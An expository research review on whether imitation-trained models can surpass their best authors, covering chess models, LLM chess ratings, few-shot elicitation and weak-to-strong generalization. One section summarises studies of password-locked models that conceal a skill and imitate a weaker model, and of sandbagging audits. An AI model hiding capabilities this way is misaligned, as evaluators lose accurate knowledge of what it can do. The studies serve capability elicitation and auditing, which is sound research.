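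| Temperature | Five players with different mistakes | One grandmaster and 999 club players |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 40% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.0002% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature helps in the example of the five players, but it suppresses the grandmaster's move. Raising it makes that move more common, along with every rare blunder, because the formula depends only on how probable a move is.

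Zhang and colleagues prove that if authors each respond perfectly to some inputs and at random to the others, a low-temperature model of them outperforms each of them. If a position has 30 legal moves and the 999 club players choose among them completely at random, each move gets 33.3 votes on average, and the grandmaster's move wins with 34.3. In practice, a model would have to estimate the probabilities extremely well to detect a difference of one vote. Club players also don't choose at random. They have learned the same principles and fall for the same tempting moves, so a move that only the grandmaster finds has to compete with moves that many of them choose.

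Conditioning can recover the grandmaster's move if the model has learned it. That move becomes the most probable once the context favours the grandmaster over a club player by more than 600 to 1. With the likelihood ratio of 1.3 per move from the earlier chess example, 25 moves of evidence would be enough, and a header giving the player's rating might be too. Low temperature then helps, because the model plays the grandmaster's move every time instead of sometimes.

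Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026), in *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data*, ran something close to this experiment. They trained small transformers on 100,000 paths across a grid containing penalty squares. An expert avoided these squares, while a novice walked straight through them until, after two steps on penalty squares, an expert took over and corrected the route. In some versions of the data, each part began with a label showing whether the novice or the expert was acting.

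Only 500 of the paths, or 0.5%, came from an expert acting alone. On routes where a novice would have crossed squares that carried a penalty, a model trained with labels and prompted with the expert label found the best path about 30% of the time. A model trained without labels almost never did. Without labels, the share of best paths grew in proportion to the expert's share of the data, as expected from the averaging argument.

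The 0.5% figure overstates how rare the expert was, because the corrections also carried the expert label and appeared in many of the other paths. When Yu and colleagues replaced those paths with ones by a novice alone, the models did worse whenever experts supplied 5% of the data or less. A champion who left only games, with no comments on anyone else's play, might therefore be harder to learn from than this experiment suggests. Models trained only on labelled paths also failed completely when given no label, but labelling only some of the training paths fixed this.

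Knowing who produced each example can help a model even when nobody has labeled those people's skill. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that needs no other information about the people. The method assumes that each person acts either as the best policy would or at random, with a probability that depends on the person and the situation. It then estimates the best policy and everyone's expertise together, giving more weight to people whose actions fit the policy. The method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 tests, which included human chess endgames, and the policy it learned could outperform the best person in the data.

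This method would probably not favor the lone grandmaster's move, though. If most people agree on a different move, the simplest explanation under the method is that the majority is skilled and the grandmaster is guessing. The method works best when experts agree with one another and novices don't.

### Experts who write about what they know

A question's topic can partly substitute for a label. Abreu and colleagues use the term skill selection for when a model beats its authors by following different ones on different subjects. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 60%. If each wrote 80% of the text in their own field and the other wrote the rest, a perfect imitator would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%, in both fields. The imitator would beat both authors on the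 test at temperature 1, without any voting. If the two had written equal amounts in each field, the imitator would score 60%.

Abreu and colleagues prove a condition that any such case must meet. For two authors a and b, it is

E[(r_a − r_b) · (g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r_a is author a's expected reward on an input, g_a is the probability that the text about that input came from a, and the average runs over the test inputs. In other words, authors must tend to write more where they're better. This is necessary but not sufficient. An author who was better at everything and wrote slightly more would satisfy it, and a model of both authors would still do worse than that author alone.

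In their experiment on the fictional world, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, which were grouped into topics. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. Accuracy rose as experts kept more strictly to their own topics, but even at the loosest setting they were five times as likely to write down a fact from a topic they knew completely as from one they knew nothing about. Secretorum's complaint about "know-it-alls" implies that real authors keep to their own topics less strictly than these experts did.

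The falsehoods in the experiment also seem to have been random, which makes them easier for experts to outvote. If 99% of people shared a misconception, each of the 1% who knew better would have to write more than 99 times as much about the subject as each of the others for the truth to win. Physicists may well do that for quantum field theory, but it seems much less likely for subjects such as diet, where nearly everyone has something to say.

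Selecting authors by topic doesn't help a model much in imitating chess champions, because club players write on the same topic. The model needs some sign within the game that a champion is playing.

### Combining what different authors know

Abreu and colleagues use "skill generalization" to mean that a model answers a question that none of the experts who wrote its training data could answer. They tested it with questions that require two facts, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. One expert knew who wrote the film, and another knew which award that writer had won. The researchers trained a larger model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, on the experts' separate facts and on 80,000 two-fact examples in which a single expert knew both parts.

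The model learned the separate facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the new questions correctly. Guessing the most common answer of the right type would have scored 20%. Rewording the training paragraphs raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate answer, the screenwriter's name, raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task back into skill selection, since each step is now a question that some expert could answer.

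Their theory is that models generalise because combining facts can be simpler than memorising every combination. Memorising requires an entry for each two-fact example, while combining requires only the separate facts and a way of chaining them. Here there were 80,000 examples and about 54,500 separate facts, so combining should have been simpler unless the chaining itself is complicated. The model still failed on most of the new questions. Evidently a transformer doesn't always learn the simplest solution. The reason here may be that it has to look up both facts in a single pass through its layers.

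If a champion's idea combines parts that ordinary players know but never put together, a model of ordinary players would have to combine them itself. The two-fact results suggest that a model can sometimes do this, but unreliably when it isn't able to work through the steps first.

Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call skill discovery, which means finding a skill that isn't in the data at all. Voting can't produce such a skill, since a move that nobody plays gets no votes. Zhang and colleagues also say that their results concern the removal of errors and give no evidence of new abstract reasoning. Programmable Mutter concludes from this that such models are better seen as a way of organising collective human knowledge than as reasoners in their own right.

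That is a fair description of the chess models in this experiment, but it needn't hold for every model that imitates people. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues mention Decision Transformer, an earlier model that learned from sequences of actions together with their results, so its users could request a better result than any in its training data. Tom Shlomi's suggestion of starting a game record with the winner's name is similar. Whether a model can achieve the requested result depends on what it learned from the weaker examples. Training by reward is a more direct way to surpass those examples.

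## How well general language models play chess

The reply to *The Soul of the Writer* used a model that can predict Magnus Carlsen's moves as its example of rare skill. The chess models described so far learned little besides chess, whereas chess is a tiny part of the training text for the general models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The general models' play is therefore a more direct test of whether a model trained on many kinds of text learns a rare skill.

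### A surprisingly good player in 2023

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues the text it receives rather than replying to messages as a chat model does. When people gave it the record of an unfinished game, it continued with sensible moves that were almost always legal. Early estimates put its strength at about 1800 Elo. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) pointed out that until that week, only machine learning models designed for games had been good at chess.

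Carlini's prompt resembled the Carlsen example. It began with a header, like those in published game records, that named Garry Kasparov as White, rated 2900, and Carlsen as Black, rated 2800. By the mixture formula, this header should shift nearly all the weight to champions, but the model still played like a good club player. Carlini thought the header made little difference but didn't compare play with and without it, so we can't tell whether the names helped.

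The chat models that followed played much worse, though they were better at almost everything else. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) describes a test by the blogger dynomight, who had a range of language models play Stockfish on a low setting. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played competitively. It still attempts an illegal move now and then, which a chess engine would never do, so one commenter's suspicion that OpenAI had secretly connected it to an engine seems unlikely to be correct.

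### Training data, chat tuning and prompt format

OpenAI may have trained its models on more and better chess games. In a December 2023 paper on another subject, the company stated that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games written as sequences of moves, all by players rated 1800 or higher. This was the closest thing to an official account that dynomight could find. People have inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on a similar collection, though the statement is only about GPT-4.

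If OpenAI removed the games of weak players, who are the most common authors, before training, then the good play of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is little evidence of whether a model can learn strong chess from beginners' games. The filter also can't explain why GPT-4 played so badly in chat, since GPT-4 was trained on the selected games too.

Another suspicion was that fine-tuning a model for chat damages its chess skill. Tuning doesn't always destroy the skill, since gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is itself tuned to follow instructions, as Carlini notes. *Rauno's Shortform* adds that many of GPT-4's losses to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came from illegal moves, and that the gap between base and chat versions is smaller in other companies' models. Those models may have had less chess skill to lose.

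The best evidence is for prompt format. According to Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by changing only the prompt. The two changes that helped most were including three examples of a position and a suitable reply, and having the model repeat all the moves so far before adding its own. GPT-4o then chose its move right after writing out an ordinary game record, the kind of text from which it had presumably learned chess.

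Three examples are too few to teach club-level chess, so most of the skill must already have been in GPT-4o's weights. This is a clear case of a latent capability in a general model. However, OpenAI had probably chosen its training games to make club-level play common.

### Ratings in late 2026

By mid-November 2026, the best general models had overtaken gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at chess, but only by reasoning, or writing out intermediate steps before giving a move. The ratings below come from a public leaderboard that estimates a model's Lichess rating for slow games, using chess programs of fixed strength as reference points.

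| Player | Reasoning setting | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | High | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | None | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 645 | 534 to 757 | 68 |
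| Random legal moves | None | 400 | Fixed | 2,003 |
| GPT-4 | None | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 |

Three years after its release, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was still the best model at chess among those that don't reason, rated about 1,000 points above GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off. GPT-4 was rated below a program that picks legal moves at random, and about 13% of GPT-4's first attempts at a move were illegal.

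The top of the list is uncertain because some models had played few games. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating rests on seven wins, five losses and a draw. At its high reasoning setting, the model's rating of 2101 came from a single game, which it lost. The intervals for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra overlap almost completely, so the leaderboard doesn't show which is stronger.

None of these models plays close to Carlsen's level. The leaderboard converts Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 2243 to roughly 2130 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. Carlsen's FIDE rating in 2025 was 2831. A player rated 700 points below him would expect to score fewer than two points in 100 games against him.

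A model's rating can also depend a lot on who measures it. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) also used a Lichess scale and rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, which agrees well with the leaderboard. But it rated GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, compared with 1587 on the leaderboard at the same high reasoning setting. The paper's test consisted of 32 games from two fixed openings, against engines rated 1978 or higher. Small samples alone probably don't explain a gap of nearly 500 points. The two tests also used different opponents and probably different prompts, and chess results are sensitive to prompts.

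### Two other rating pools

Google's Game Arena is a platform on which language models play one another. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) report 40 games between each pair of models that were current in February 2026. They set the rating of the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, to zero, which put Gemini 3 Pro at 1325, OpenAI's o3 at 1009, GPT-5.2 at 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 236. These ratings measure only the models' strength relative to one another.

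*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) rated models by playing them against a chess engine with adjustable strength, using a scale based on chess.com ratings. The highest-rated model, o3 on its low reasoning setting, reached 758, slightly above the chess.com average. The same model has a rating of 1334 on the Lichess-based leaderboard and 1009 in Game Arena. Plotting these three ratings on one chart would suggest large changes in ability where there may be none.

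Both projects also recorded how games went wrong. In Game Arena, the models played about equally well in the opening, and differences in strength appeared in the middle of the game. The weakest models often needed more than five retries per game after illegal or badly formatted moves, and only about 10% to 20% of those retries came in the first half of the game. A typical error was leaving the king in check. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that the models had partly memorised standard openings. The ranking hardly changed when games began from 20 popular openings, but this does not rule out memorisation, because popular openings are the easiest to memorise.

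In LLM Chess, 44 models each played 30 games against an opponent that chose its moves at random. Models without reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average, and reasoning models won 45.4%. Models without reasoning lost 71.9% of their games by failing to follow the instructions for submitting a move, which has little to do with strategy.

The prompt had a large effect here too. OpenAI's o4-mini, on its low reasoning setting, scored 73.3% against the random player when it had to request the board and the legal moves through separate commands, and 96.7% when the prompt supplied both and it only had to choose a move. By default the models also didn't see the earlier moves of the game, so a model that had learned chess by continuing game records couldn't use that skill directly. Models without reasoning may therefore know more chess than these results show.

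### Transformers trained on chess

These weak results don't come from a limit of the transformer itself. Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, fine-tuned a Llama language model with 1.3 billion parameters on chess positions, each labelled with the move that Stockfish considers best. Their dataset had 15 billion positions. Fine-tuning raised the share of positions in which the model found Stockfish's move from 0.6% to 58%, and the fine-tuned model's estimated rating was 2630. A smaller transformer, trained from scratch and able to attend to the whole board description at once, reached 2680. Both models chose moves without writing out any reasoning.

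A third transformer, trained on sequences of moves instead of board positions, reached only about 2000. Its task was harder because it had to work out where the pieces were before it could evaluate a move. Most of the chess in general models' training data is also written as sequences of moves, so they face the same difficulty.

The ratings come from games against weakened versions of Stockfish, and Junkin and Nathanson caution that they aren't equivalent to FIDE ratings. More importantly, every label came from an engine far stronger than any human. The experiment shows that a transformer has the capacity for grandmaster-level chess when nearly all its training is devoted to it, but not that a model would learn such play from a few grandmasters' games mixed in with those of ordinary players.

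Other attempts to fine-tune language models on chess have been less successful. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) reported a rating of 1788 for their model ChessLLM. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) used a standard formula to recalculate the rating as 1530 and noted that the model had up to ten tries at each move.

### A chess network inside a language model

In October 2026, Queen became by far the strongest chess-playing language model that also explains its moves, with a rating of 2697. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 in fast games on Lichess. Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen by joining SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters, to the neural network of the chess engine Leela. On its own, Leela's network plays at a nearly superhuman level without looking ahead. New connecting layers let the language model read Leela's activations as it writes.

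The researchers first trained these connecting layers on questions about the board, such as which pieces attack a given square. They then fine-tuned the model on several thousand explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, which brought its rating to 1782. In seven further rounds, the model analysed the positions after its own candidate moves, and the researchers trained it on the combined analysis, using Stockfish to filter out mistakes. These rounds raised the rating by another 915 points.

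To see what Leela contributed, they replaced its network with a written list of the pieces and their squares and repeated the training up to the 1782 stage. The rating fell to 514, roughly the lowest their test could give, since they assigned the same figure to another model that had lost all 32 games. On tactical puzzles, the share of positions in which the model's first move wasn't a mistake fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. They didn't run the later rounds without Leela because generating the data is expensive, so nobody knows how much the language model could have learned from those.

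Keeping Leela but skipping the questions about the board also produced a rating of 514. The model had access to a near-superhuman player's activations but couldn't use them because it had never learned to interpret them. A skill can evidently be present somewhere in a network and still be useless to the part that produces the answer.

Queen doesn't merely copy Leela's choices. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, it disagreed with Leela 53.8% of the time, although choosing another of those moves would barely weaken its position. Its explanations are weaker than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, gave Queen 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts and gave itself 3.61. Some of that difference may come from the judge's bias towards its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that Queen sometimes describes patterns that aren't on the board.

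### Memorised patterns or understanding

A good puzzle score doesn't show that a model understands chess in general. Tang trained KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter model, on 13.3 million puzzle positions and their solutions. It found a correct move in 81.7% of positions from new puzzles in which one side can force checkmate. ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on chess games and text about chess, found one in 27.9%. Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained language models.

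Tang had removed the test positions from the training data, so KinGPT had learned patterns that carry over to new puzzles rather than memorising the answers. Human players also find many checkmates by recognising patterns. A version of KinGPT trained on 54,681 positions from Stockfish's games solved only 2.2% of the puzzle positions and usually failed to produce a legal move. This version had less than a two-hundredth as many positions to learn from, so the comparison can't show whether skill at games transfers to puzzles.

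ChessGPT's results also depended on how it was tested. Its developers had reported that telling it how the position stood raised its accuracy on checkmate puzzles from 26.5% to 71.4%, but in Tang's test the same hint raised it only from 27.9% to 30.5%. When ChessGPT was given ten attempts, at least one was correct in 58.7% of positions. Ten attempts raised the accuracy of the general model from which ChessGPT was made only from 1.2% to 2.0%. Training on chess had therefore given ChessGPT a good deal of skill that its first answer often didn't show.

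Small changes to a game record can reveal a model's shortcuts. In standard notation, a plus sign after a move means that it gives check. The blogger Prince describes a small transformer trained only on game records, in which every check was marked this way. When researchers removed the sign, the model had nearly a 40% chance of choosing an illegal move, and almost none of the features that normally detect check became active. The model could apparently track the pieces well enough to play, but it relied on the plus sign to recognize check, which any beginner can see on the board.

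*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tested general models on 3,500 questions at five levels, from the rules to judging who is winning. It found persistent weaknesses at every level, including the rules. Human players almost always learn the rules before tactics. The models' knowledge is more uneven, so a model that answers a hard question correctly may not know the easier material it builds on.

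### Absent, hidden or worked out

Some people conclude from such failures that the models never had the skill. In *LLMs aren't world models*, yosefk (2025) describes beating a chatbot by playing weak, unusual opening moves, which made it lose track of the board by move 9. yosefk thinks training wouldn't teach a model where the pieces are, because this knowledge would hardly improve its predictions of the text.

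That argument is wrong about models trained on chess alone, since Karvonen's small model learned from game records to track the board almost perfectly. It is more plausible for general models, whose training rewards learning chess much less, and it may well be right about some of them. But GPT-4o played better with a better prompt, so a chatbot's bad game is poor evidence that it never learned chess.

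Reasoning complicates this further, because a model may work out a move that it wouldn't have found without reasoning. On the leaderboard, the same model often has very different ratings depending on how much it reasons. The number of games is in brackets.

| Model | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 328 (20) | 1866 (27) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 175 (30) | 1010 (17) |
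| GPT-5 | 220 (54) | 1085 (22) |
| GPT-5.2 | 645 (68) | 1072 (62) |
| GPT-5.5 | 103 (20) | 501 (55) |

Some of this improvement seems to come from real calculation. When Kolasani and colleagues raised o4-mini's reasoning setting from low to medium, its blunders fell from 11.2% of moves to 4.2%, and the share of moves that were the best available rose from 10.8% to 19.5%. Strong models also build up a lead in the middle of the game, which suggests calculation because few of those positions can have been in the training data.

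To reason about a sacrifice, a model still has to generate the move first and then evaluate the resulting position. GPT-5.5 gained nothing from extra reasoning beyond its low setting, where its rating was 523. Claude Fable 5.2 with high reasoning had a lower rating than the much older Gemini 3.1 Pro. This could be due to differences in how much chess the companies included in training or in the reward training that produces reasoning.

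Reasoning might also work partly like dynomight's prompt, by getting a chat model to write out the game or the board before it answers. Gemini 3 Flash made a legal move on its first attempt 92.4% of the time with minimal reasoning and 97.9% with medium reasoning, so some of its gain came from making fewer illegal moves. One way to test whether reasoning mostly draws out skill the model already has would be to turn reasoning off and have the model continue a plain game record. If its rating rose from 328 to near 1600, most of the skill would already have been in its weights, but if the rating barely changed, the model would be working out its good moves during each game.

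## What fine-tuning on a few examples can bring out

Suppose fine-tuning a language model on ten worked algebra solutions raises its score on new problems from 5% to 60%. Ten solutions are too few to teach algebra, so most of the skill must already have been in the model's weights. The same reasoning applies to GPT-4o's chess, where three examples in a prompt helped bring out club-level play.

### What a few examples can teach

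The inference depends on how much information the examples contain. If a model has a loss of 1 bit per token on a 300-token solution, that solution contains 300 bits that the model couldn't predict. Picking out one of a million skills the model already has takes only about 20 bits. Building a complicated skill from nothing presumably takes far more than 300 bits.

The skill has to be complicated, because a few examples can easily teach a model something as simple as putting its answers in a box. The test problems must also differ from the examples, or the model could succeed from memory. On questions with four options, a model that learns only to reply with a letter will raise its score from 0% to about 25% by guessing.

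Even when these conditions hold, a model may have had all the parts of a skill before fine-tuning and learned from the examples how to combine them. A large improvement therefore shows that the model already had most of what the skill requires, but not necessarily the whole skill.

The best control is to give the same fine-tuning to a model known to lack the skill. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, did this with small models that write children's stories. They trained some models on stories that included plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. A control model had been trained only on stories without twists. Finally, they fine-tuned all the models to write twists and counted how many stories had one. The table shows the two cases in which the models trained to stop writing twists produced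 them at the same rate as the control before this last fine-tuning.

| Model | Before | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

After 3,000 steps, the control had caught up. Someone who looked only at the end of training would conclude that all three models had the skill from the start, or that none did. The difference is in how quickly they improved. (Almost all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories.)

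Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure this difference in bits:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

The sum is the model's total loss on n training examples, with each loss measured just before the model trains on that example. L_test(θ*) is the trained model's average loss on new examples. The difference, called the excess description length, is the information the model absorbed that helps on new examples. It is about zero if the training labels are random, because nothing the model memorises helps on new examples.

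The first few examples help most when a model already has a skill, and later ones help less and less. If the model still has to learn the skill, each example can at first help more than the one before, because a skill with many parts may not work until the model has seen nearly all of them. If a skill has 100 parts and each example shows one at random, the model needs 519 examples on average to see every part.

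Donoway and colleagues also tested cause and effect by first teaching models a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, and then fine-tuning them on a target task that used it. These models needed 10 to 100 times less information than models that hadn't been taught the skill first. The companion paper, *Bits That Count*, reports that when a model already had a skill, a single example could often bring out a large fraction of its best performance.

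Donoway and colleagues also note that an improvement on only a few test problems barely changes the average score, just as a rare skill barely lowers the training loss. A test of ordinary chess positions could therefore miss a large improvement in the few positions where a champion's skill matters.

### Skills hidden behind a password

Researchers can check the inference directly by hiding a skill in a model and seeing whether a few examples bring it back. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned each locked model on good answers to prompts without the password and measured how much of the skill returned.

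The four main tasks were writing code, solving competition maths problems, explaining what was wrong with faulty code, and answering multiple-choice questions from a test called MMLU. The locked models had 7 billion parameters, and the weak model they imitated had 1 billion on most tasks.

For the three tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations weren't much better than 4. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer is easier to memorise and less informative. The second reason is consistent with the fact that a choice among four options carries at most 2 bits of information.

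With enough demonstrations, the model was nearly as accurate without the password as with it on every task except explaining faulty code. The researchers had used reward training to improve that skill before hiding it, so the hidden skill was better than the demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from the strong model itself, this gap closed too.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their hidden level, however many demonstrations they received. This is a problem for anyone trying to bring out a champion's skill, since few people can write demonstrations at that level.

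Unlocking also spread from one subject to another. After 512 demonstrations in one branch of maths, a model recovered its skill in the other branches, and demonstrations of easy problems restored its skill at hard ones. In a model locked on both code and maths, demonstrations of one helped unlock the other. The effect persisted when each subject had its own password, although it varied between subjects on MMLU. A few hundred computer programs contain very little about competition maths, so this spread is better evidence than a high score on the demonstrated task that the model already had the skill.

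Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, was less reliable. The researchers had the locked models attempt problems and rewarded correct answers. This recovered most of the performance on code and on explaining faulty code, provided the model's default answers were good enough. In maths, a model locked to imitate the 1-billion-parameter Pythia so rarely found a correct solution that there was little to reward. Fine-tuning first on a few demonstrations of medium quality helped.

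### How far the password result extends

These experiments show that fine-tuning on a few examples can bring out a skill the model already has. They can't show whether a model learned a rare author's skill, because Greenblatt and colleagues chose skills they knew were present.

The hidden skills weren't rare, either. During locking, each problem appeared with both a strong and a weak answer, so half of the answers showed the skill, whereas a champion played in only one of every 10,000 games in the earlier chess example. A password is also an unusually simple condition, and one switch may have controlled several subjects. But a champion's way of playing might be present only as scattered parts, with no switch that turns them all on.

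Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that naturally hidden skills may be less prominent inside a model than the ones they locked. They also tested tiny models locked from the start of training instead of afterwards. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data, though still a small amount. The locks on the larger models could also be fragile. On two of the four tasks, even fine-tuning on the weak model's answers raised accuracy slightly.

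Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, developed another way to hide skills and compared methods of recovering them. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but steering the activations did not. Only fine-tuning recovered the hidden coding skill in their new models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that a skill locked with a password may be easier to recover than one hidden for other reasons.

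Other recent work examines skills that nobody hid on purpose. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the gap between a model's original performance and its performance after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

A hundred parameters at 16 bits each hold 200 bytes, about as much as two or three short sentences. That might be enough to set the format of the answers or select a skill, but not to store the skill. When a model solved difficult problems after fine-tuning of only a hundred parameters, nearly all of the ability must have come from the rest of the model.

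The tasks in *Bits That Count* include arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. A great many people write about these, so we can't tell from the results whether a few examples would bring out an ability that only a handful of authors have.

### How much of a model fine-tuning changes

In the 2023 LIMA project, Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a capable chatbot by fine-tuning it on about 1,000 carefully chosen examples. They concluded that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with people. This idea is known as the superficial alignment hypothesis.

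*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters of the hypothesis rely on different kinds of evidence. Some emphasise how few examples a model needs, others how few parameters have to change, and others that good behaviour sometimes requires no further training. Critics, including Lambert and Raghavendra et al., reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with large amounts of fine-tuning. They argue that the improvement should have stopped early if the model already had the skill before fine-tuning.

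The two sides may be describing different parts of the same process. A thousand examples could bring out most of what a model can already do, and a million could teach it more. According to the 2026 paper, nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" well enough to settle the argument.

Comparisons of what models write have the same difficulty. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Lin and colleagues that base models and their fine-tuned versions choose nearly the same tokens and differ mostly in stylistic words. But one different token can decide whether a maths solution is right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that transferring only the superficial part of fine-tuning to a base model was enough to make its answers safe and inoffensive, but a gap remained on maths problems and on a test of truthfulness.

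Jain and colleagues looked inside networks to see what fine-tuning had changed. They trained small transformers to count how often a given letter, such as a or b, appeared in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only b. In some versions, most or all of the fine-tuning strings had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

Whether a model took this shortcut depended on how often it had practiced counting b in its original training. When b made up only 0.1% of the counting examples, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. When b had been common, the model usually learned to count b properly, as long as the shortcut failed on some training strings.

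The models that took the shortcut still had the old ability to count occurrences of "a". After gentle fine-tuning, removing 5 to 15 neurons let the models count them again, but made them worse at the new task. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a "wrapper" around an existing skill. Retraining only Maia-2's output layer similarly changed which moves the model chose without changing its underlying features.

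This experiment is the most relevant because it varied how rare the skill was, and its result is discouraging. If a model barely learned a champion's skill, fine-tuning it on a few of the champion's moves might only adapt a club player's skill to produce those moves. The model would then do well on positions similar to those examples but fail where champions and club players disagree for some other reason. However, counting letters is far simpler than chess, and the rare skill in these models had little chance to share parts with common ones.

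### Labels from a weaker model

If only weak demonstrations are available, some of a stronger model's skill may still come out. OpenAI researchers Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

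PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after fine-tuning on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

Across 22 language tasks, students almost always outperformed their supervisors. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median recovery was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

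These experiments used far more than a few examples, so the argument for latent skill rests instead on the questions the supervisor gets wrong. Its labels don't contain the correct answers to those questions, so a student that answers them correctly must be getting the answers from somewhere else.

A student that outperforms its supervisor might just be averaging out random errors in the supervisor's labels, as in the earlier example of five chess players. Burns and colleagues found that students did much better than their labels when the errors were random, but hardly better when the students could reproduce the errors exactly.

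Other results suggest that knowledge from the original training also helps. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. Fine-tuning on weak labels also made the correct answers easier to read from the student's activations, which contained better information than the labels. On a subset of the tasks, a linear probe trained on correct answers was 72% accurate before this fine-tuning and 78% after it, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct answers.

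Too much training on weak labels can hide this information. With unlimited labels, a student would learn to imitate the supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised recovery by 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

Burns and colleagues worry that their method may give overly optimistic results for future models with superhuman skills, because their student models' training data already included human-level work on many of the tasks. This matters less for the question of rare human authors, whose work is also in the training data. But the amount of that work still matters, and most of these tasks test common abilities.

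Later researchers have found the effect less reliable. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues found that students often did worse than their supervisors when the test data differed from the training data. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its theoretical setting, this kind of training doesn't converge on the correct answers even with more data. The research organisation EleutherAI tested several modifications and found that only one, a version of the confidence term, showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

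### Weak labels and easy puzzles in chess

Burns and colleagues also tested models on chess puzzles from Lichess. The models received the moves leading up to a position and had to predict the best next move. Supervisor models labelled 50,000 puzzles to train the student models. In the same paper, the researchers disclosed OpenAI's filter on chess data, so strong club play was common in the models' original training data.

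The results were weaker than on the language tasks. Students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when the supervisor and student were closer in size. With the same supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, the opposite of the pattern in language tasks. Some students with very weak supervisors played worse than the same model without fine-tuning, so the weak labels had hidden skill the model already had.

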